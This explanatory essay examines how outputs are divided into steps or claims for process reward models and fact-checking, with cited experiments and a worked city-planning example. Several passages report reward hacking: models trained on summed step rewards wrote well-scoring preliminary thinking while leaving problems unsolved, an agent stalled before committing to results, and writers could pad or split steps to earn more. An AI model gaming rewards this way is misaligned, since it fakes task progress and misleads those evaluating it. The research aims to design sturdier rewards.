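# What counts as a reasoning step in writing, code, plans and dialogue

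## Why checking by steps needs a definition of a step

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually writes out some working before it gives a result, such as lines of algebra, a chain of reasons or a sequence of actions. People who train or test a model can use outcome supervision, which relies on a verdict on the final result only, or process supervision, which relies on verdicts on the intermediate steps. The checker that gives these verdicts may be a person, another model or a program, and a unit is any part of the output that receives its own verdict. Someone must therefore divide the output into units before process supervision can be used. The early experiments used school mathematics, where dividing the output seemed to need little thought.

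Those experiments showed that the two kinds of supervision can produce similar error rates on final answers but different reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared them at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with the right final answer, human raters found a bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. These rates depend on how many raters had to mark an error. The first drops to 7.9% if both had to mark it and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

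A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger advantage at OpenAI, using harder problems and about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. When choosing among 100 candidate solutions to recent exam and competition questions, the checker trained on steps picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the checker trained on outcomes. The two checkers had different training data, which may explain part of the gap, but training on steps also did better in a smaller experiment that matched the data.

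### What step verdicts are for

The checker in that experiment was a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Developers use step scores in three ways, and a set of steps that works well for one use may work badly for another.

One use of checking by steps is to locate an error. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark only the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a false statement or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps this convention on the grounds that the meaning of "correct" becomes ambiguous for steps after the first error. For example, a line of algebra can follow validly from an earlier line that is wrong.

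Step scores are also used to rank whole outputs. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N solutions, the checker scores every step, and a rule called the aggregation turns each solution's step scores into one number. The checker that is best at finding errors is not always best at ranking. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba compared two PRMs. They trained the first on about 860,000 solutions with automatic labels, which they made by having a model finish each solution eight times from a given step and recording whether it reached the right answer. They trained the second on about 264,000 solutions with human labels. Choosing among eight candidates, the first averaged 65.9% and the second 64.9%, but on a test of finding the first wrong step, the first scored 40.1 and the second 56.5. They suggest that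 the models writing the solutions often reach right answers through flawed steps, so a checker that tolerates the flaws loses nothing in the ranking.

The remaining use of step scores is as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Step rewards are more precise than a single reward for the whole answer, which, as *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, penalises the right steps in a failed answer and reinforces the wrong steps in a successful one. But the model can learn to produce steps that score well and solve nothing. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of this to the usual practice of adding up the rewards still to come, which makes the total depend on the number of steps. Their model learned to write preliminary thinking, which scored well, and to leave the problem unsolved. They also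 saw outputs shrink to a single step, or to none. Replacing the sum with the lowest step reward made training far more stable. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, whose step reward kept rising late in training while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Phasing out the step reward partway through training reduced the problem.

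### A function that divides and scores

Many definitions of a PRM pass over the cutting. In *VersaPRM* (2025), for instance, a PRM is a function that takes a chain of k steps and returns k scores between 0 and 1, so the steps arrive ready-made. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, start one stage earlier, with undivided text. Their PRM is a function f that takes a text y and returns a sequence of pairs:

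f(y) = ((y₁, r₁), (y₂, r₂), …, (yₙ, rₙ))

Here y₁ to yₙ are consecutive stretches that together make up the whole text, and each r is the score of its stretch. The function both divides the text and scores the stretches, so segmentation, the rule or procedure that divides the text, is as much a part of the PRM as the scoring. An outcome reward model is the case where n is 1, so choosing between outcome and process supervision means choosing the granularity, or how large the stretches are.

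GRPO is a common training method that samples a group of answers to one question and rewards each answer, as a whole, relative to the group's average. Sullivan and Koller proved that, under mild assumptions, this amounts to rewarding steps whenever some of the answers begin with the same words. A step boundary falls wherever two answers start to differ. These steps are strange units, because nobody chose the boundaries and a new sample would put them somewhere else.

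The scores also differ in meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a step label records whether the step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be right given the text so far. Zhang and colleagues call a model that estimates this probability a value model and distinguish it from PRMs proper. A true but useless remark can get the top score for correctness without changing the probability of a right final answer.

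### How the cut changes the score

Lightman and colleagues define the score of a solution as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as the product of the step scores. The main alternative they tried is the minimum, which gives the solution the score of its weakest step. Suppose every step has a 0.95 chance of being right:

| Number of steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
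| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

If a checker gives every step a score of 0.95, the product of the scores is 0.77 for five steps and 0.36 for twenty. Some of that drop is justified, since twenty chances to go wrong are worse than five. But suppose the twenty steps are the same five, each cut into four. The work is unchanged, so its chance of being right is still 0.77. A consistent checker would have to give each quarter-step about 0.987, because four such scores multiply to 0.95. The product would then stay at 0.77, but the minimum score would rise from 0.95 to 0.987. If the checker instead gave each smaller piece 0.95, the minimum would stay the same and the product would fall by more than half, only because the steps were divided differently. Both the product and the minimum can therefore mislead, and which one does depends on whether the checker's confidence rises as the pieces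 shrink.

The argument also depends on each score being the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right. If each score is instead the chance that the solution will eventually succeed, the last score already estimates that chance for the whole solution, and multiplying all the scores counts the same uncertainty several times.

The choice of rule can matter a lot, but it made little difference when Lightman and colleagues selected among 1,860 solutions per problem. The product of the step scores found a right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%, though they note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Zheng (2026) gives an example of that bias in *StrictPRMBench*. A solution with step scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a product of 0.454. Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product to 0.648, even if the argument needed that step. If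 the other scores stay the same, deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product, whereas the minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest.

A real checker rescores the shortened text, which can cancel the gain. Zheng therefore tested seven scoring models on mathematics problems with 32 candidate solutions each, replacing one candidate with a copy of another that lacked a necessary step. The selected solution changed 9 to 10 percentage points more often under the product than under the minimum. Whether such changes do harm is less clear. With one recent PRM, the product and a version of it corrected for length chose different solutions on 216 of 500 problems, but the product got 372 answers right and the corrected version got 369. Many solutions in mathematics share a final answer, so two methods can choose different solutions and still get the same answer. The choice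 could matter more for essays, because two that reach the same recommendation may still deserve very different marks.

### Where boundaries come from

A calculation is easy to divide into steps because a line usually states one result, the result follows from earlier lines by a rule that the checker knows, and the last line holds an answer that someone can compare with a key. Researchers still create some of this structure themselves, as Lightman and colleagues did when they trained their model to put each step on its own line. Others divide the same kind of text differently. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ends a step at the first line break after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It contrasts this with earlier work that cut at sentence ends or at words such as "wait" and "therefore". In their survey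 *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues say that a PRM needs "a clear definition of what constitutes a reasoning step", and list methods that merge neighbouring steps or place boundaries by the model's confidence.

A definition of a step is needed even more outside mathematics, where PRMs are already used. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers code, robotics and agents among other applications. Code has many visible marks where it could be divided, but a line may mean nothing without a definition two hundred lines away. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) observe that cutting at every line can give hundreds of steps for one program, and they prompt the model to write separate functions so that each can serve as a step.

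An essay is divided into sentences, but one sentence may hold two claims and the reason for a third, and the support for a conclusion may be pages earlier. A plan consists of actions, which are wise or foolish more often than true or false, and whether an early action is wise may depend on what happens later. Dialogue is divided into clear turns, but its reasoning doesn't belong to a single speaker, since a reply that would be fine as an answer to one question can be a blunder as an answer to another.

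A short piece of advice shows the difficulty. Suppose a city asks a model whether to make a shopping street car-free, and the model writes:

> The city should close Mill Street to cars. During last year's trial closure, visits to the street rose by 20%, so the shops there earned more. Closing the street costs the city £300,000, and it would therefore pay for itself within three years.

The paragraph contains three errors. The first is a false claim (a claim is a statement that can be true or false on its own), because visits actually rose by 12%. The second is within a single inference, the move from premises to a conclusion. More visits do not establish that the shops earned more, because the extra visitors may have bought little. The last error is in the link between two sentences. The third sentence relies on the second, which gives the wrong kind of support, because the shops' earnings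 do not repay the city, which would need to receive £100,000 a year to recover its money in three years.

A checker that gives the whole paragraph one verdict can reject it without showing where it fails. If the verdict covers only the recommendation, the checker might not reject it at all, since closing the street might be a good idea for reasons that aren't in the paragraph. Splitting the paragraph at the full stops gives three units, but the second contains two errors and gets only one verdict. A checker that reads the earlier text can mark the third sentence wrong, though the error is in how it connects to the second. Stopping at the first error also works less well here than in algebra. The check would end at the 20% figure, and correcting that to 12% would leave the other two errors uncorrected.

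Researchers have proposed six main units for checking. The first and simplest is the text between two marks, such as line breaks or full stops. The second is a single claim, so the checker judges the 20% figure separately from the shops' earnings. The third is a single inference, so the checker judges whether the claim after "so" follows from what comes before it. The fourth, used for plans and agents, is a decision, meaning a point where the system could have done something else. The fifth is whatever the checker can accept at once. The sixth is the whole output, because some faults in conversations and long documents don't belong to any single part.

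## A step as text between two marks

Most researchers who train or test a PRM choose a mark, such as a blank line, and treat the text between two marks as a step. This is practical because a program can find the marks without understanding the text, so everyone who applies the rule to the same output gets the same units, and every word belongs to exactly one of them. If the marks fall in bad places, developers can train the model that writes the output to place them better. On this view, researchers don't have to settle what a reasoning step is, because the pieces only have to be small enough to judge and large enough to make sense.

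### How the line break became a step

The convention goes back to PRM800K, the set of step labels Lightman and colleagues collected and released. They used a few examples to prompt a model to write solutions with one step per line, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained their generator further on them. They did this to make the generator use this format, not to teach it mathematics. One solution they showed to labellers starts by calling the numerator of a fraction x. The next line gives the denominator as 3x − 7, the third sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, and two more lines turn this into 5x = 6x − 14.

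The labellers marked each line positive, negative or neutral. A positive line was both correct and reasonable to write at that point, and a negative line was incorrect or unreasonable. Neutral lines were ambiguous, such as a subtly misleading remark or a technically valid but poor suggestion, and the researchers could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. In advice like the Mill Street paragraph, a sentence can easily be true but beside the point, and so unreasonable. The line breaks also fix where the program reads off a score, because the PRM reads the whole solution once and makes a prediction at the last token of each line.

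Later researchers often split text at line breaks even when the model had not been trained to end each step with one. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, split text at blank lines and cite PRM800K as evidence that these breaks often match a solver's moves to a new subgoal. But the PRM800K labellers judged lines they were given and did not decide where a step should end. Models without that training place blank lines according to their layout habits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 139 blank-line units per solution and the newer MiniMax-M2 about 431.

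### The marks in use

The "vast majority" of work in this area starts a new step at every blank line, according to Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*. They point out that this can split a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a simple list of cases. It also works badly on a model that mostly uses single line breaks. Their own rule ends a step at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so a phrase such as "we have:" stays with the equation it introduces. However, a paragraph ending in a formula with no full stop runs on into the next. They scored their checkers on the boundaries that came with the test sets, so their results don't show whether the new rule is better.

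Cutting at sentence ends gives smaller units. In *PDCR*, a method for training models that reason about images, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cut at line breaks or sentence ends, which they describe as the more common and lightweight choice. They also considered explicit labels such as "Step 1:" and "Step 2:", which show exactly where each step starts, but a model usually has to learn to write these in a separate round of supervised training that their method skips. They also mention boundaries based on the model's confidence, which fit better with the idea of a step as a decision.

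Splitting text by a token budget takes almost no account of its content. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* allows about 350 tokens per step and at most 25 steps, so a very long output gets longer steps. This limits the number of steps however the model formats its output, but a boundary can easily fall in the middle of an argument.

Discourse markers, words such as "wait" or "but" that signal a change of direction, follow the content more closely. *Beyond Imitation* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) splits reasoning at words from a fixed list, but only after a minimum number of sentences, because models often write several such words in quick succession. In one example, a geometry problem whose answer is 81, the model reaches 81 early and then starts to doubt it. A segment that opens with the model wondering whether the triangle has different sides lowers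 the estimated chance of a right final answer by 0.125. The next segment begins "Wait, no", returns to the correct triangle and raises the chance by 0.625. The markers in this example fall exactly where the reasoning changes direction. However, they depend on a model that thinks aloud, and a finished essay or report rarely contains the word "wait".

### Teaching the writer to place the marks

The most developed version of this approach has the model mark its own steps as it writes. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, call these steps chunks and define them by three rules:

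- A chunk serves one clear objective, such as setting up an equation, carrying out a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
- Its lines form an unbroken logical flow, and a new chunk begins as soon as the focus or purpose shifts.
- A new chunk also begins when the work enters a new phase, for instance when the solver stops solving for a variable and starts checking the answer, or inserts an explanatory aside.

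To teach a model these rules, Xiong and colleagues had it write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. They then gave the rules to a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which marked the chunks in each solution eight times. They kept only the marked versions that reproduced the original text exactly and followed the format. They fine-tuned the original model on these versions, and it then included the marks as it wrote its solutions.

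The training barely changed accuracy. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller of the two models went from 44.2% to 44.7% and the larger stayed at 73.3%. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger, while the solutions became slightly longer. In one example, blank lines had separated the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation that followed, and had split a single simplification into about five units. The trained model kept the simplification in one unit.

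Xiong and colleagues then labelled every chunk automatically by having the model finish the solution 16 times from the end of the chunk, much as Zhang and colleagues had labelled steps at Alibaba. Under one labelling rule, a chunk is good if any of the 16 attempts succeeds. Another rule is based on the success rates before and after the chunk. For the smaller model, a chunk is bad under this rule if the rate after it is at most 80% of the rate before it.

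Under this second rule, a passage's label can depend on where the text is divided. Suppose all 16 attempts from the start of a passage succeed, compared with 14 of 16 from its midpoint and 12 of 16 from its end. As a single chunk, the passage gets a bad label because the success rate at its end is 75% of the rate at its start. If the passage is split at the midpoint, that figure is 87.5% for the first half and about 86% for the second, so both halves get good labels.

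StepWiser, a judge trained on these labels, writes out an analysis of a chunk before giving its verdict. It learned by reinforcement learning, earning a reward for each verdict that matched the label. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematics solutions, the larger StepWiser judge scored up to 61.9. A judge given supervised training on the same chunks, which gave verdicts without analysis, scored 39.7. StepWiser also improved solutions when the model writing them produced one chunk at a time and had up to five attempts to replace a chunk that StepWiser rejected. Average accuracy on two test sets rose from 57.4% to 63.3% for the larger model and from 31.2% to 36.9% for the smaller one.

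These gains come from the whole method, and much of the credit may belong to the judge. Xiong and colleagues tested the cut separately with the smaller model, training judges on blank-line units and on chunks:

| Training of the judge | Label based on | Blank lines | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | any success | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised | change in success rate | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | any success | 32.4 | 36.1 |
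| Reinforcement learning | change in success rate | 31.0 | 36.2 |

With supervised training, how the text was split made no real difference to average scores on ProcessBench, but with reinforcement learning, chunks scored about four to five points higher than steps split at blank lines. Xiong and colleagues suggest that blank lines produce many uninformative units, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to this noise. Chunks also took less computation to label, because there were 37% fewer of them. Labelling for the larger model took about two weeks on eight processors. They didn't try the method on models that write long working, where blank lines give more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each, but they expect it to help most there.

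### How much the cut matters

A more sophisticated way of dividing the text would improve little if most units separated by blank lines already hold one coherent piece of thinking. The best evidence that they do comes from Chen and colleagues, who sorted 277,534 units of mathematical working into 17 kinds of mental process, such as deduction, forming a hypothesis or checking earlier work. Of these units, 82.2% held exactly one kind, about 16% held two and 2% held more.

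They also split 100 solutions by sentence. The share of units with a single kind of process rose from 73.2% to 89.0%, but the average number of units per solution rose from 111.7 to 182.3. The overall mix of processes stayed broadly the same, with the largest changes being a 6.15% rise in deduction and a 3.34% fall in organising information. This makes sense if long derivations split into several sentences while a summary of known facts takes a paragraph. For someone who wants to know what kinds of thinking a model does, splitting by sentence adds 63% to the labelling work and changes the resulting mix little.

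A model assigned most of the labels. Human experts checked the other 9,841, starting from a model's suggestions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.811 overall. It was 0.594 when every category counted equally, because the model did worse on rare categories.

Even perfect labels would not show that paragraphs are good units for finding errors, because a paragraph can contain one kind of process but several inferences. One of Chen and colleagues' examples of deduction computes the area of a triangle, states a ratio between three lengths and works out three fractions from it. It gets a single label, which would be the same if one of the fractions were wrong. To learn whether how a text is divided affects error checking, researchers would have to divide texts with known errors in both ways and count the errors found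 and the false alarms. The StepWiser comparison comes closer to this, since ProcessBench measures whether a judge finds errors, but the comparison varied the division only in the training data and left the test steps unchanged.

Gwak and colleagues tested the blank-line cut on another task, choosing the best of five answers. They measured the model's uncertainty at each step and found that better answers tended to have few sudden jumps in uncertainty between neighbouring steps, but uneven uncertainty across the whole solution. They repeated the test with windows of 2,048 tokens and with cuts at words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", and concluded that their findings were robust.

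Their numbers support this only in part. With the long windows, picking the answer with the fewest jumps and picking the one with the most gave identical accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test set. This is probably because they count a change as a jump if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average change, which is impossible with fewer than 11 changes. A solution needs 12 windows to have 11 changes, and so more than 22,500 tokens. No change in a shorter solution can count as a jump. The result for overall unevenness held in eight of the nine combinations, but with the discourse markers it held in only four, with two ties and three reversals. Each test set had 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. These checks also used a single random seed, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

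Step size had a clearer effect in *Stepwise Penalization*, which uses step scores to train a model to write less. With 150 tokens per step instead of 350, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 83.6%, apparently because many small steps seemed to contribute little and received too much of the penalty. With 650 tokens, accuracy on a harder competition set fell from 33.9% to 29.0%, and solutions became more than 50% longer. So how a text is divided into steps may matter a lot when the scores are used in training, even if it matters little for describing the text.

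### When the marks move

Wang and colleagues object to letting a model divide the text. They argue that a model asked to insert step markers into a long solution will put them in different places each time and may change the wording, so that the checker judges text the original model never wrote. They give no figures for how often either happens.

Xiong and colleagues handle the problem of changed wording well. They discard any marked version whose text differs from the original, and once the model that writes the solutions has learned to place its own marks, there is no second text to compare. But their procedure doesn't require the marks to agree. If the larger model divides one solution in eight different ways and reproduces the text each time, all eight versions can pass the filter, and the model that writes the solutions then learns from examples that may contradict one another. Some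 variation may be tolerable for training a judge, but two laboratories that want to compare error counts need the same units.

A more serious worry is that a writer rewarded for each step can change the number of steps to earn more. If each acceptable step adds to the total reward, the writer gains by splitting its work or adding true but trivial remarks. If each step carries a penalty, it gains by using fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of behavior when they summed step rewards.

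In a milder example, one comparison run in *Stepwise Penalization* applied the same penalty to every step. Average length fell from 9,775 tokens to 2,250, and accuracy on one hard competition set fell from 26.7% before training to 25.2%. Another run set the total penalty by how far a solution exceeded a target length and spread it evenly over the steps. It ended at an average of 4,676 tokens and 32.9% accuracy on the same set. Since a token budget fixed the size of the steps, the model could reduce their number mainly by writing less. A writer that places its own marks could reduce the number more easily, by keeping the text and leaving out the marks.

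One reply is to take the minimum of the step scores, as Cheng and colleagues did, since an extra step can't raise it by itself. Another reply is to reward progress. Yang and colleagues estimate the chance S of reaching the right answer at each boundary and score step m by the change:

reward of step m = S(m) − S(m−1)

When these rewards are added up, the values at the middle boundaries cancel, so a passage's total reward is the final chance minus the initial one, and adding marks does not change it. Suppose the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.8. As one step, the passage gets 0.6. If the writer splits it into three, with the chance at 0.5 and then 0.4 in between, the steps get 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which also add up to 0.6. Yang and colleagues use this property to reduce noise by merging neighbouring steps that all help or all hurt, which removes errors in the middle estimates.

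The cancellation works only for a plain sum. *Stepwise Penalization* gives credit only when the model's confidence in the right answer passes its previous peak. If confidence goes from 0.2 up to 0.8 and back to 0.5, the passage earns 0.3 as one step but 0.6 if a boundary falls at the peak. (The method uses logarithms of these probabilities, but the effect is the same.) Rewarding progress also requires estimating the chance of reaching a known right answer, which mathematics problems usually have but a recommendation about Mill Street does not.

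### Mill Street between marks

A blank-line rule and a budget of 350 tokens both leave the Mill Street advice in one piece, with all three errors inside. If the writer corrects only the 20% figure, the checker should reject the advice again, and the writer can't tell from the verdict that anything has improved.

Splitting the text by sentence separates out the recommendation, which contains none of the errors. But the false figure and the faulty inference are still in the same sentence, and the remaining error lies between the second and third sentences.

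The other marks divide the paragraph in odder ways. StepWiser's rules might put a boundary before the third sentence, where the subject changes from the shops to the city's costs, but the first two errors would still share a chunk. Cutting at "so" and "therefore" separates the 20% figure from the shops' earnings, but it also splits the last sentence between "it would" and "therefore pay for itself", leaving two fragments that no checker could judge alone. The only punctuation between the false figure and the faulty inference is a comma, and a program that cut at every comma would also split £300,000.

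## A step as one claim

A step can be defined as one claim, wherever its words appear in the text. If someone wrote out the false figure in the Mill Street advice as its own statement, "Visits to Mill Street rose by 20% during last year's trial closure," a checker could judge it separately from the rest of its sentence. Annotators who mark argument components in essays choose spans of the original text, but a claim in this sense may combine words from two sentences or use new ones. Segmenting a text this way is a kind of rewriting, which researchers call decomposition. It usually takes a person or a language model.

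### Decompose, then verify

The method comes from fact-checking, and most current versions descend from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much of what language models write about people's lives agrees with Wikipedia. Its unit is the atomic fact, "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". The procedure, now known as decompose-then-verify, has five stages. Suppose a biography of the actor Liam Neeson says he became known in the mid-1990s for his role in *Schindler's List*, which Steven Spielberg directed.

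1. A language model splits the sentence into claims, such as "He became known in the mid-1990s" and "Steven Spielberg directed *Schindler's List*".
2. The model makes each claim self-contained, for instance by replacing "he" with "Liam Neeson". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
3. A search tool looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed source or on the open web.
4. A checker, usually another language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
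5. An aggregation rule combines the verdicts.

FActScore had no separate second stage. Its aggregation rule is the share of claims that the source supports:

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's score is the average of f over its answers, leaving out refusals. In the original study, one group of people corrected claims that a model had drafted, and another group compared the claims with Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. When two people judged the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which model had written it.

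The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute a verdict, that every claim matters equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions fairly well. Advice fits them less well, since people can dispute a recommendation and one wrong cost estimate may matter more than ten correct dates. The score also doesn't account for what a text leaves out, and a text can score well even when its true claims are arranged to mislead.

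Newer systems do more work before they split text into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each sentence with the original question and the two sentences on either side. It picks out the part that evidence could confirm or refute and makes that part self-contained. It then lists relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time or negation, and finally writes the claims. When the system judges a single sentence, one unsupported claim is enough to fail it.

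*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) adds a stage to claim extraction for handling ambiguous sentences. If a sentence credits AI with advances in two fields at two companies, it may mean both fields at both companies or one field at each. When the surrounding text doesn't show which is meant, the paper's system, Claimify, discards the sentence. With every model tested, it discarded at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason.

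Such filters can remove too much. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that SAFE, a successor to FActScore, added a relevance check, which critics found also removed many verifiable claims. Filtering is a bigger problem when checking reasoning. Claimify is designed to drop opinions and recommendations, but the facts in a piece of advice are often there to support them.

### Why a sentence can be too large

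The best argument for treating each claim as a step is that a sentence mixing true and false statements has no single correct verdict, since either "supported" or "unsupported" would be wrong about part of it. Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 atomic facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

A sentence that is only partly right could get a third label, "partly supported", but Min and colleagues object that the label's meaning is subjective and that annotators may often disagree about it. A strict rule that fails any sentence containing an error is easier to apply, but it hides large differences. In their example, one biography gets two thirds of its facts right and another gets a tenth right, yet both score zero under the strict rule. Judging each claim separately distinguishes the two biographies and shows the writer what to correct.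 Hu, Long and Wang note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that studies have found both gains and losses in the accuracy of the final verdict.

The same argument applies to pieces smaller than a sentence. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) breaks sentences into questions and answers about their predicates, the words that state an action or relation. For "discovered", the questions might be who made the discovery, what it was and when it happened. Sentences averaged 6.3 question-answer pairs, and for 27% of the predicates the source supported only some of the answers. So even a statement built around one verb can be partly true, and the argument against sentences doesn't establish where to stop splitting.

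### How small is atomic?

Metropolitansky and Larson think there is no clear point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Their example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", splits naturally into one claim per state, but someone could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They therefore leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good decomposition.

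Current instructions to models differ even on that first split. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) tells the model to keep related information together, so if one verb applies to several objects, they all go in one fact. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses grammar, and treats a claim as too large if it contains, for example, an adverbial clause or a second clause with its own subject. A clause beginning with "because" is an adverbial clause, so this rule would separate a reason from what it is a reason for.

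Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, took a definition from philosophy. Following Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and later work on the meaning of sentences about events, they define an atomic claim as one that gives a property of an individual or a relation between two individuals, where events count as individuals. They decomposed 21 example sentences by hand in this way and used them to prompt a language model. Then they compared the result with other methods on 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The biographies and the source stayed the same, and only the decomposition changed. These are five of the methods:

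| Method | Claims per biography | Share that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Grammar rules (PredPatt) | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

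Wanner and colleagues conclude that FActScore is sensitive to the decomposition method, so part of a model's apparent accuracy comes from how someone split its text. That is right, but the lowest score belongs to PredPatt, a method that often misrepresents the text. For instance, it turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Without PredPatt, the averages lie between 33.0% and 35.3%, and the methods with the fewest and the most claims have the same average. The number of claims alone had little effect on the overall average.

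The effect on a single model can be larger. GPT-4 scored between 51.1% and 56.1% with the methods that prompt a language model to do the splitting, and it scored higher than ChatGPT with each of them. With PredPatt, GPT-4 scored 35.6%, slightly below ChatGPT's 36.8%.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Doing so raised every method's average score by 2.5 to 4.2 points. But excluding PredPatt, the methods' averages still ranged from 35.6% to 38.0%, about as widely as before. The filter removes claims that the decomposer invented, but it provides no basis for choosing between two faithful decompositions of different granularity.

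### Measuring the split

To compare decompositions directly, Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore, the average number of claims per passage that the original sentences support. Their Russell-style method came first with 42.3, more than twice the 20.0 of the WiCE prompt. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a model could get a high score by paraphrasing the same claim many times, and that the measure doesn't show whether anything is missing. Huang uses three measures instead. Completeness is the probability that the claims together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. The remaining measure, semantic entropy, penalises repetition. It puts claims into one group if either follows from the other, and then computes

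−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Three different claims score 1.10. Adding a paraphrase of one of them lowers the score to 1.04, but adding a fourth different claim raises it to 1.39. This removes the reward for paraphrase, and "California exists" would probably gain nothing because it follows from a claim already on the list. But splitting a date of death into separate claims about the day, the month and the year would still raise the score, so the measure doesn't say when to stop either.

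*FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer list of criteria. One of them, fabrication, matters especially for reasoning. It occurs when a decomposition adds something the text doesn't assert. In one example, a text forecasts that sales will reach 30 million if growth stays the same as the year before. A decomposer that extracts "growth will stay the same" has turned a condition into a claim. Proofs and plans contain many such suppositions, and a checker that treats them as assertions will report errors that aren't there.

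Another approach chooses the size of a claim to suit the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) measures granularity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of atomic facts in a claim. One checker was most confident at 0 (one fact per claim) and another at 2 (four facts). Magomere and colleagues build on this by rewarding their decomposer when its claims lead the checker to the right verdict. It produced 8.14 claims per input on average, compared with 22.92 for FActScore's prompt and 1.66 for a system that used the checker's confidence to learn when to split claims. This is a sensible way to tune a particular system, but it doesn't define a claim, because the scale counts atomic facts and so can only be used by someone who can already recognise one.

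Manual checks suggest that current decomposers make few outright mistakes. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that 409 of 410 claims were faithful to the text and 397 made sense on their own. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, 11 of 120 decompositions had problems, and correcting them changed the score by only 0.006 on average across the whole sample. But two decompositions can both be free of mistakes while one is much coarser than the other, so these results don't show that scores are stable across granularities.

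### Claims cut from their context

A small claim may also lose its meaning outside the original text. No one can check "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. Restoring the context can repair the claim, but it puts back material that the split had removed.

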